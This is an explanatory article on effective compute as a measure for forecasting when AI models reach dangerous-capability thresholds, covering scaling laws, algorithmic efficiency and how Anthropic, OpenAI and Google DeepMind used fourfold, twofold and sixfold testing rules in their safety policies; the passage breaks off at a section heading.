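# Effective compute as a measure for forecasting when AI models reach capability thresholds

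## What effective compute is and how it is used to date a capability threshold

Effective compute measures how much training an AI model has had, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, multiplied by an estimate of how many operations an older, fixed method would need to match each one. A model with ten times the effective compute of another should perform about as well as the other would have if its developer had used ten times as many operations to train it and changed nothing else.

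Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI models will reach a given level of ability. From 2023, the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used it in their policies, committing to retest their models for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew by a set multiple. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the multiple to trigger tests, though the idea still appears elsewhere in its policy.

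### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model consists mostly of parameters, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts little by little as it works through a body of text and predicts what comes next. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip. An Nvidia A100 processor can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would reach 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten weeks, though in practice they run slower. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

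Outsiders who don't know how long the chips ran can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in its training text, then by six. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this method for the open models in their study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its estimate is 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

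More compute generally makes for a better model, and it does so with some regularity. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to that regularity. The simplest version has the form

L = k × C^(−α)

where L is the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better), C is training compute, and k and α are constants. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025), which carries the approach over to image generators, puts the exponents in the original work on language models by Kaplan and colleagues between 0.05 and 0.095. Those are small numbers. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and another ten times cuts what remains by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

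This is why people in the field describe increases in compute as multiples. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP makes a large difference to a training run that was going to use 10²³ and no visible difference to one that was going to use 10²⁶, while a tenfold increase has much the same effect on both. In base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase is a step of one, and the scaling law becomes a straight line, log L = log k − α log C.

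For someone worried about a risk such as cyberattacks, a model's scores on tests of the relevant skill matter much more than its loss. A test score can't follow a straight line for long because it can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve instead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the usual form, score = σ(a + b log C), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To get a straight line again, researchers convert each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and plot it against the logarithm of compute.

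### Algorithmic efficiency and the formula

Two models trained with the same compute a few years apart can differ a good deal in performance, because the later one benefits from better designs and training recipes. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement by how much less compute the newer method needs to reach the same performance.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early and influential study from OpenAI, measured how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. A version of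 ShuffleNet needed 25 times less by 2018, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

The figure of 44 is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30 if training had stopped there. The choice of target accuracy also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target and that low targets tend to understate progress. Using a statistical model of many classifiers, it estimates that efficiency doubles roughly every nine months. The figure of 44 also excludes whatever AlexNet itself gained over its predecessors. Hernandez and Brown thought that advances of that kind, where a system does something for the first time, might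 be worth a factor of 100 or more.

They then combined efficiency with the growth of compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold. In a section they call more speculative than the rest, they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective training compute. To explain this figure, they imagine someone scaling up the models of 2012 with more operations, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until the scaled-up models match those of 2018. Effective compute is the amount of compute this would take.

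The general formula is

E = C × A

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline year, and E is effective compute. A equals 1 for a model built with baseline methods. A model with 10²⁵ FLOP of training and methods five times as efficient as the baseline's has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵. The unit is still the FLOP, but a FLOP of baseline quality. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, log E = log C + log A. So if compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows two and a half times, effective compute grows tenfold.

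*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of effective compute from a scaling law in which loss depends separately on the number of parameters and the amount of data. It assumes that better methods make each parameter worth a fixed percentage more every year, and each token too. Since compute is about six times the product of parameters and tokens, the two yearly gains multiply into a single gain for compute. If the value of a parameter and the value of a token each doubled every 16 months, the value of a unit of compute would double every eight months, which is close to the paper's estimate for language models.

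*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of a single technique as a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train two models with compute C, add the technique to one, and record the performance of both. They then estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would perform as well as the one with it. The gain is C′/C, so a technique that helps as much as five times the training compute would have has a gain of 5. This figure applies only to a particular test and a particular family of models. For example, a model that has learned to use a calculator is better at sums but may be no better at anything else.

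In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in tests on small language models that such gains are not fixed properties of the techniques, so multiplying them together does not give a reliable A. Multiplying the gains they had measured one at a time predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the same changes together delivered only 7.9-fold. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. They therefore write the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. The A in the simple formula is one value of that function, at a particular scale and against a particular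 baseline, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

### Bookkeeping and reading from performance

In bookkeeping, an analyst counts a training run's FLOP and multiplies the total by the efficiency gain since a baseline date, assuming a yearly rate of improvement. The analyst doesn't have to run the model, which may not even exist yet. For example, if a company plans a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for two years after the baseline, and the analyst assumes that efficiency triples each year, the run's effective compute is nine times its physical compute, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute in this sense. Each real FLOP grows "more potent" as algorithms improve, and the adjusted total feeds into the rest of the model.

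Effective compute can also be estimated in the opposite direction, from performance. The analyst starts with a baseline family, a set of models that share a method and differ in size, and the scaling curve that fits their scores. The analyst then finds the new model's score on that curve and reads off the compute at which the baseline family would have reached it. That compute is E, and efficiency is calculated as E divided by C instead of being assumed.

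Suppose baseline models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP answer 27%, 50% and 73% of a test's questions correctly. In log-odds, those scores are about −1, 0 and 1, so each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit. A new model answers 88% correctly, which is about 2 in log-odds. The baseline trend reaches that score at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new model's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer used only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, its training was five times as compute-efficient as the baseline's.

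Ruan and colleagues turned this into an explicit method. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. Within a family, the most important of the three rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how much ability they gained per FLOP. Ruan and colleagues could therefore express any model's ability as the compute that a reference family, Llama-2, would have needed to match it. Since the method needs only scores, it works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The developers' policies also defined effective compute by performance. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a fourfold increase means an improvement as large as training the baseline model with four times the compute would have produced. Google's *Frontier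 Safety Framework* describes a performance measure based on scaling laws.

The two approaches can give different figures for the same model. Bookkeeping gives every model of a given year the same A, so a botched training run gets as much credit as an excellent one. Reading from performance would give the botched run a lower figure, but it also counts anything that raises the score, including practice on material that resembles the test, and its answer changes with the choice of test and baseline family. It can also require extrapolation. In the invented example, the largest baseline model had 10²⁴ FLOP and the reading was 10²⁵, where nobody had trained a baseline model to check. Hernandez and Brown had already pointed out that scaling laws make it possible to estimate gains that would be too expensive to observe. But such estimates depend on the old curve continuing to hold, and they depend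 on it more as new models exceed the baseline models by more.

The two methods also differ in when they can be used. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute but much harder to measure. They favour raw compute as a first filter for regulators, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Bookkeeping also gives an estimate before training, but it requires assuming a value for A. Reading from performance requires at least a partly trained model to test.

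### Inability claims and why they expire

Developers have reason to care about the distance to a threshold because of how they argue that their models are safe. The simplest argument is that the model is too weak to do the damage. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define such an inability claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model that could help someone build a weapon but refuses to do so relies on a safeguard, so it needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability, whether or not they spelled the argument out.

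Nobody can test the claim directly, since that would mean attempting the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines the usual alternative, which is to break the claim down into specific red lines and collect evidence that the model does not cross them. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the worry is that a person without security training could, with the model's help, match a security apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag exercises stand in for real attacks. If the model can't bring a novice up to the apprentice's level on the puzzles, it presumably can't do so on a power grid either, but the developer has to argue for that premise separately.

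*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives three more conditions for the argument to hold. Fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) must reliably bring out abilities the model already has. The testers must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm. And the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.

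An inability claim holds only while the model stays incapable. A model can become more useful to an attacker after the test, because someone fine-tunes it again or builds better software around it, so Goemans and colleagues want a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change. The developer's next model is a bigger problem, because it will probably be more capable from the start and the old test result doesn't apply to it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and, as systems become more powerful, to move to arguments from control measures and then from the model's trustworthiness. Those arguments take time to prepare, so a developer would like some warning of when the inability argument will stop holding.

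Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From test results to a date

If ability rises predictably with log E, and log E rises predictably with time, a forecaster can estimate when models will reach the threshold.

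1. Choose a test that stands in for the dangerous ability, and decide which score on it would mark the threshold.
2. Give the test to a series of models and work out E for each of them.
3. Convert the scores to log-odds, plot them against log E, and fit a line.
4. Extend the line to the threshold score and read off E*, the effective compute at which a model should reach it.
5. Take the distance from the newest model to E* in logarithms, and divide it by the yearly growth of log E.

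Written as a formula, with G for the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, the last step is

years to threshold = log(E*/E) / log G

In an idealized example, three models have effective compute of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and they score 2%, 5% and 12% on a test where the threshold is 50%. In log-odds, the scores are about −4, −3 and −2, and the threshold is 0. A line through these scores rises one unit for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so it reaches the threshold at 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the newest model's effective compute. Physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency two and a half times, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so the threshold is two years away.

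Converting to log-odds makes a large difference to the forecast in this example. A forecaster working from the raw percentages would see a gain of seven points in the latest step and 38 points still to go, and might conclude that the threshold was more than five years away. On the S-shaped curve, the score rises from 12% to 27% in the next step and to 50% in the one after.

The same arithmetic converts a given increase in effective compute into a length of time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that tests again at every fourfold increase will test about every seven months.

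How the forecaster obtains E matters at two points in the procedure. If the forecaster infers E from a model's test scores, those tests must not include the one being predicted. Otherwise the points fall on the baseline's curve automatically, and the close fit is not evidence. Before predicting scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues removed it from the tests behind their measure of ability, because leaving it in would have made the prediction trivial.

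The other point concerns the future growth rate of E in the last step. No one can score a model that doesn't exist yet, so this rate has to come from bookkeeping, that is, from expected spending on compute and an assumed gain in efficiency. A forecast can use performance readings for past models and bookkeeping for future ones, as long as both methods use the same baseline and roughly agree about existing models. If efficiency triples every year according to bookkeeping but only doubles according to performance readings, the forecast date depends on which rate the forecaster believes.

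Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to forecasting, with each full round of tests, how much the results would improve by the next round through further training and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic described these forecasts as informal for the time being and hoped to make them reliable enough to use in judging risk.

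## Anthropic's rule of testing at every fourfold increase

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. Models at this level show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable, or add too little to what a search engine can find, to make a catastrophe noticeably more likely. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks meant to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own.

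Putting Claude 2 at ASL-2 was an inability claim, and Anthropic needed early warning of when that claim would stop holding for its newer models. A finished ASL-3 model is dangerous even if it is never released, because someone could steal it, so Anthropic committed to having stronger security in place before training one. A test at the end of training would come too late. But testing during training is awkward, because serious tests take a long time and usually involve fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that it might overshoot a level it had meant to stop short of.

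To limit the overshoot, Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It would also design the tests to give warning while a model was still some way below the dangerous level, aiming for a safety buffer of sixfold effective compute.

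### The margin between the two multiples

With a sixfold buffer, the warning tests go off at E*/6, where E* is again the effective compute at the dangerous level. The worst case is a model that falls just short of E*/6 and passes. The next test isn't due until effective compute has grown fourfold, and by then the newer model is at 4 × E*/6, or two thirds of E*. Another factor of 1.5 would take it to the dangerous level. In general,

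margin = buffer / interval = 6/4 = 1.5

The scheme works only if the buffer is larger than the interval between tests. If both were fourfold, a model could narrowly pass one test and reach the dangerous level by the next.

Anthropic meant the margin to let training continue during testing. If effective compute across the industry grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, it takes about nine weeks to grow by a factor of 1.5. Compute can grow faster within a single training run. With a constant number of chips, the compute used in a run is proportional to the days elapsed, so a run that reaches the test point on day 60 will be at 1.5 times that level on day 90. If testing took longer than 30 days, testers would have to stop the run or let it use up the margin.

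Fixed multiples also bunch the tests at the start of a run. If a 100-day run ends at 100 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and nothing but compute changes along the way, the fourfold increases fall on days 4, 16 and 64.

The buffer also allowed for the possibility that a test partway through training could make a model look weaker than it would turn out to be. A half-trained model hasn't yet had all its fine-tuning, and Anthropic noted that performance might not rise steadily with compute in the middle of a run. Anthropic committed to doing some fine-tuning for its mid-training tests and relied on the buffer to cover any remaining underestimate.

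To build a sixfold buffer, testers have to know which test score corresponds to a sixfold shortfall in effective compute. Suppose a score of 50% marks the dangerous level, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one unit to the score's log-odds. A sixfold shortfall then lowers the log-odds by 0.78 units, so the warning should be set at a score of 31%. If scores rise three times as steeply, it should be set at 9%. A team that used 31% when scores actually followed the steeper curve would have only a 1.8-fold buffer. A model could then score below the warning level on one test and cross the threshold well before the next.

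For higher safety levels, Anthropic suggested that it might test at every twofold increase, or enlarge the buffer to allow for the pace of post-training improvements. If the buffer stayed at sixfold, testing at every twofold increase would leave a threefold margin but require twice as many tests over the same growth in effective compute.

### What Anthropic would do after a warning

If a model triggered a warning test and Anthropic already had the security measures for the next level, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model really was. Anthropic labelled the possible findings 2a to 2d.

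Rule 2a dealt with false alarms. If the test turned out to have a buffer of more than sixfold, and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would build new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. The company could therefore overrule its own alarm, but not quickly, because any update needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

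Rule 2b covers the case in which the warning was correct and the model was close to the next level. Anthropic would then keep training paused until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place. The multiples were supposed to trigger the warning while a model was still a little short of the danger, so that training could wait until the company was ready.

Rule 2c applied if a model had already passed the next level during training, which would mean that the buffer or the testing interval had failed. Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and senior staff, including the chief executive, would meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then investigate and change the policy, for example by testing more often.

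The last rule, 2d, covered models already on sale. If Anthropic learned that testers had failed to bring out a model's full abilities and that the model could set off the warning after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether, because the buffer should keep even an underestimated model below the dangerous level of capability.

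Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Before each training run, it would forecast internally what the new model could do and how likely it was to reach the next level. The forecasts would inform executives and the board, but no rule depended on them.

### Measuring the jump by loss

In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this by measuring how a model's capabilities scale, for example using cross-entropy loss (the L in the scaling law) on a test set.

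Loss is convenient to measure because a developer can calculate it at any point in a training run, without fine-tuning the model or writing test questions. But loss falls slowly as compute grows. With the exponent α at 0.05, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%, and a further 1.5-fold increase lowers it by only 2%. A 1% error in the loss would therefore change the estimate of effective compute by more than 20%.

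Loss on a general test set is also an average over all kinds of text. If a new model had improved mainly at chemistry or programming, the average would understate its gains in the abilities that worried Anthropic. Loss is a poor measure of gains from fine-tuning too, although the definition nominally included fine-tuning, so Anthropic relied mostly on the tests every three months to detect those gains.

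### The first year in practice

Anthropic replaced this version of the policy on 15 October 2024 and published a review of how well it had kept to it. The review was the company's own, and in it Anthropic listed four shortcomings:

- It had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which, on one reading, it was obliged to do.
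- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers).
- In one domain, which it did not name, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. This is easy to accept for the delay, because effective compute that grows tenfold a year rises by about 2% in three days. The missing techniques are more concerning, because underestimating a model uses up part of the buffer without anyone noticing. Anthropic thought serious underestimation was unlikely and had started to track such gaps.

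The missing buffer matters most because the margin of 1.5 comes from dividing a sixfold buffer by the fourfold testing interval, and in one domain nobody had established that buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this was acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

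If capabilities improve smoothly, a rough prediction probably won't be far wrong. But quantitative predictions also depend on smooth improvement. If capabilities began to improve in jumps, Anthropic would need a reliable buffer more than before but would find it harder to calculate one.

### Version 2 keeps the interval and drops the buffer

Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in version 2 but removed the sixfold buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer to require. It still describes the buffer as an aspiration.

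Without a buffer, the testing interval limits how much a model can improve before the next full test, but it doesn't show how far the model is from a threshold. Anthropic now had to show after each full round of tests that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in post-training techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. If it couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision.

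The Responsible Scaling Officer could also shorten the interval for a model that tested just below a threshold, limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic had suggested shorter intervals for whole safety levels in 2023, but now it could apply one to a single model, provided that someone could tell how close the model was to the threshold.

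### "Notably more capable"

The fourfold jump also had a different function in version 2. Anthropic would do a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. If it wasn't, no further testing was necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. If it was, Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of tests and decide what to do within about a month.

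A model counted as notably more capable if it showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out its abilities had accumulated since the last full round of testing. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect. Six months that included a major discovery therefore counted the same as six months of small refinements to prompts.

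Six months was twice the period in the 2023 policy. Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. That is a reasonable complaint, but the longer period allowed more untested improvement to build up. An informal estimate elsewhere in version 2.2 puts post-training improvements at a factor of about three a year, which is 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. Under the 2023 rules, a model just short of both triggers could have improved by up to 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3 times, which is within a sixfold buffer. Under the new rules, it could have improved by up to 6.9 times, which exceeds that buffer. Anthropic had not known how to build the sixfold buffer in any case.

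Anthropic also changed its definition of effective compute. It kept the comparison with a scaled-up baseline, but instead of using loss on a general test set, it planned to track performance during pre-training on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This deals with the problem of averaging over all kinds of text, since gains in dangerous areas count for more.

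The result now depends on how the domains are weighted, which Anthropic did not specify in the policy. A new model might perform as well on coding as the baseline would have with six times the compute, and as well on science as it would have with twice the compute. If the two domains count equally and the analyst averages the logarithms, the overall increase is 3.5-fold and the model doesn't need a full round of tests. If coding counts for two thirds, the increase is 4.2-fold and the model needs one. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute "an open research question", said that it would explore different methods, and warned that it might replace the concept with another metric similar in spirit.

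### Pausing at 1×

Anthropic's only other use of effective compute in version 2 was to decide when to pause training. If tests showed that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, it could use interim measures, such as storing the model on an isolated network that met the standard. In the meantime, it would not train any other model with comparable or greater capabilities. It would compare each model in pre-training with the one that needed the safeguards and pause as soon as the newer model reached 1× its effective compute, meaning that it performed equally well. Training could resume once Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard, even if it had not yet met the separate standard for releasing a model to users.

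A multiple of 1 is much easier to measure than a multiple of 4. A developer only has to test two models on the same datasets to see whether they perform equally well. To show that one has four times the effective compute of the other, the developer must also estimate how well the baseline would have done with four times the compute, which requires a scaling curve. The 1× rule also didn't require a forecast, because it applied only after a model had turned out to need stronger safeguards.

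### The end of the multiple in 2026

Anthropic was already using looser comparisons before it gave up the fourfold trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A fourfold rule can't help with that problem, because it only sets when the tests are run, and Anthropic had already run them and was struggling to interpret the results.

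Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger two weeks later, when it replaced the whole policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. If it releases a model between reports that it judges to be "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The policy does not define "significantly" as a particular multiple. Anthropic must also publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

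In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a response to what it had learned in more than two years with the policy. It gave a fuller explanation in the policy itself, arguing that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote that it could not specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

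The new trigger has milder consequences than the old one. Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that set off a warning test unless the next level of security was ready. From February 2026, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it has a significantly more capable model. The company still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but those commitments don't depend on a scheduled test. The 2023 tests could also fall in the middle of a training run, whereas a model's release or its use inside the company triggers the new analyses.

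A judgment about which models need a closer look has an advantage over the multiple, because whoever makes it can consider everything a model can do, including the post-training gains that Anthropic had only been able to count in months. But it is harder to hold a company to a judgment. Outsiders couldn't have recalculated the fourfold figure from the policy, which left out the weights. Still, to avoid a full round of tests, Anthropic would at least have had to arrive at a number below four by a method it had settled on, whereas "significantly" doesn't set a number.

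Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, Anthropic now compares a new public model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly in a Risk Report or a system card (the document it publishes about an individual model). The idea of effective compute still appears in a footnote to the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic uses an "effective scaleup" to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress would mean.

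Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In 2024, the company had defended its rough predictions by saying that capabilities were improving smoothly. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed another part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

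## The twofold and sixfold rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's first. Both companies tied their tests for dangerous abilities to effective compute, but OpenAI chose to test at every twofold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase, compared with Anthropic's fourfold. Neither company explained how it chose its number, and both had dropped their numbers by April 2025.

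### OpenAI's twofold rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. To keep the ratings current, OpenAI would run tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". TheZvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes an OpenAI summary that applies the twofold rule specifically to training runs.

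OpenAI did not define effective compute in the framework. It gave no baseline method and did not explain whether it would estimate the figure from a model's performance or calculate it from the number of operations. It also did not state what the doubling was relative to, though it presumably meant the last version tested.

The separate mention of breakthroughs makes the rule harder to interpret. Under the usual definition, a major algorithmic breakthrough already counts as a large increase in effective compute, so OpenAI wouldn't need to list it. OpenAI may have meant something closer to physical compute, or it may have wanted a second trigger for breakthroughs that were obvious before anyone had measured them. The difference affects when tests are due. If a new model has 1.5 times the training compute of the last one and its methods are 1.5 times as efficient, its effective compute is 2.25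 times as large, so it needs a test under the usual definition but not if only physical compute counts.

OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a safety buffer like Anthropic's sixfold one. Its restrictions applied both to models that had reached a given risk level and to models that OpenAI forecast would reach it. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, OpenAI's staff discover a much more effective way of prompting. They update their scaling estimates and project that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has adequate safeguards. A better prompt doesn't change the compute used in training, so this discovery would not have set off a trigger based on physical compute. However, forecasts and buffers both depend on the accuracy of the scaling estimates behind them.

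Neither the beta framework nor its successor mentions a test that the twofold rule triggered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies, describes how OpenAI tested whether two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help with biological weapons. OpenAI was therefore testing for dangerous abilities while the rule was in force, but these results don't show how much effective compute separated one test from the next. An outsider would need that figure for each test to check the rule, and OpenAI had not committed to publishing it. The framework provided for independent audits, but their purpose was to check that OpenAI reported its results accurately.

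TheZvi warned that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily meet them while defeating their purpose. The twofold rule was particularly vulnerable to this because OpenAI also decided what counted as a doubling.

### Google DeepMind's sixfold rule

In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model would reach one, for example, if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with limited security. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It described the framework as exploratory and hoped to implement it by early 2025.

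Google defined effective compute, in a footnote, as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Model size and dataset size add information even though training compute is about six times their product, because the balance between them also affects performance. A model that is far too large for its dataset will do worse than a well-balanced one trained with the same compute, so a measure based on performance should give the oversized model a lower effective compute. Google didn't specify which scaling law or which tests it would use.

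The footnote also contains a rough conversion. Google cautioned that effective compute has no direct relationship to model size, but estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It didn't show its working, but the upper figure follows from compute being proportional to size times data. If a developer increases both by the same factor g, compute increases by g². For a sixfold increase,

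g = √6 ≈ 2.45

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 245 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as much.

A sixfold increase in effective compute could give the lower figure in at least two ways. The developer could double the size of the model and triple the data, since 2 × 3 is 6. Or better methods could supply part of the increase. If they are 1.5 times as efficient, physical compute only has to grow fourfold. When model size and data grow equally, each grows by the square root of 4, so the model doubles in size. In principle, better methods could supply the whole sixfold increase without any change in the size of the model, so the conversion can only be rough.

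Google planned a set of early warning tests for critical levels. A model "passed" by showing enough of the dangerous ability to trigger the warning. Google would design the tests so that it was confident a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

That gave Google a sixfold buffer, like Anthropic's, but its testing interval was also sixfold. Its margin was therefore 1 (Anthropic's was 1.5), which left no time to run the next test or act on its result. The true margin may have been larger, because Google wanted models to pass before they reached the sixfold point, but it didn't say how long before.

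A model could also nearly reach both limits at once, with almost sixfold growth in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning progress since its last test. If three months of post-training improvements add a factor of 1.3, as Anthropic's informal estimate implies, the combined gain between tests could be up to a factor of 7.9, so a buffer of exactly six would be too small.

If a model triggered a warning before the right safeguards were ready, Google would pause its deployment or further development, or add protocols such as more precise warning tests. Unlike Anthropic in 2023, Google did not commit to pausing in every such case.

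### Whether a small multiple is better than a large one

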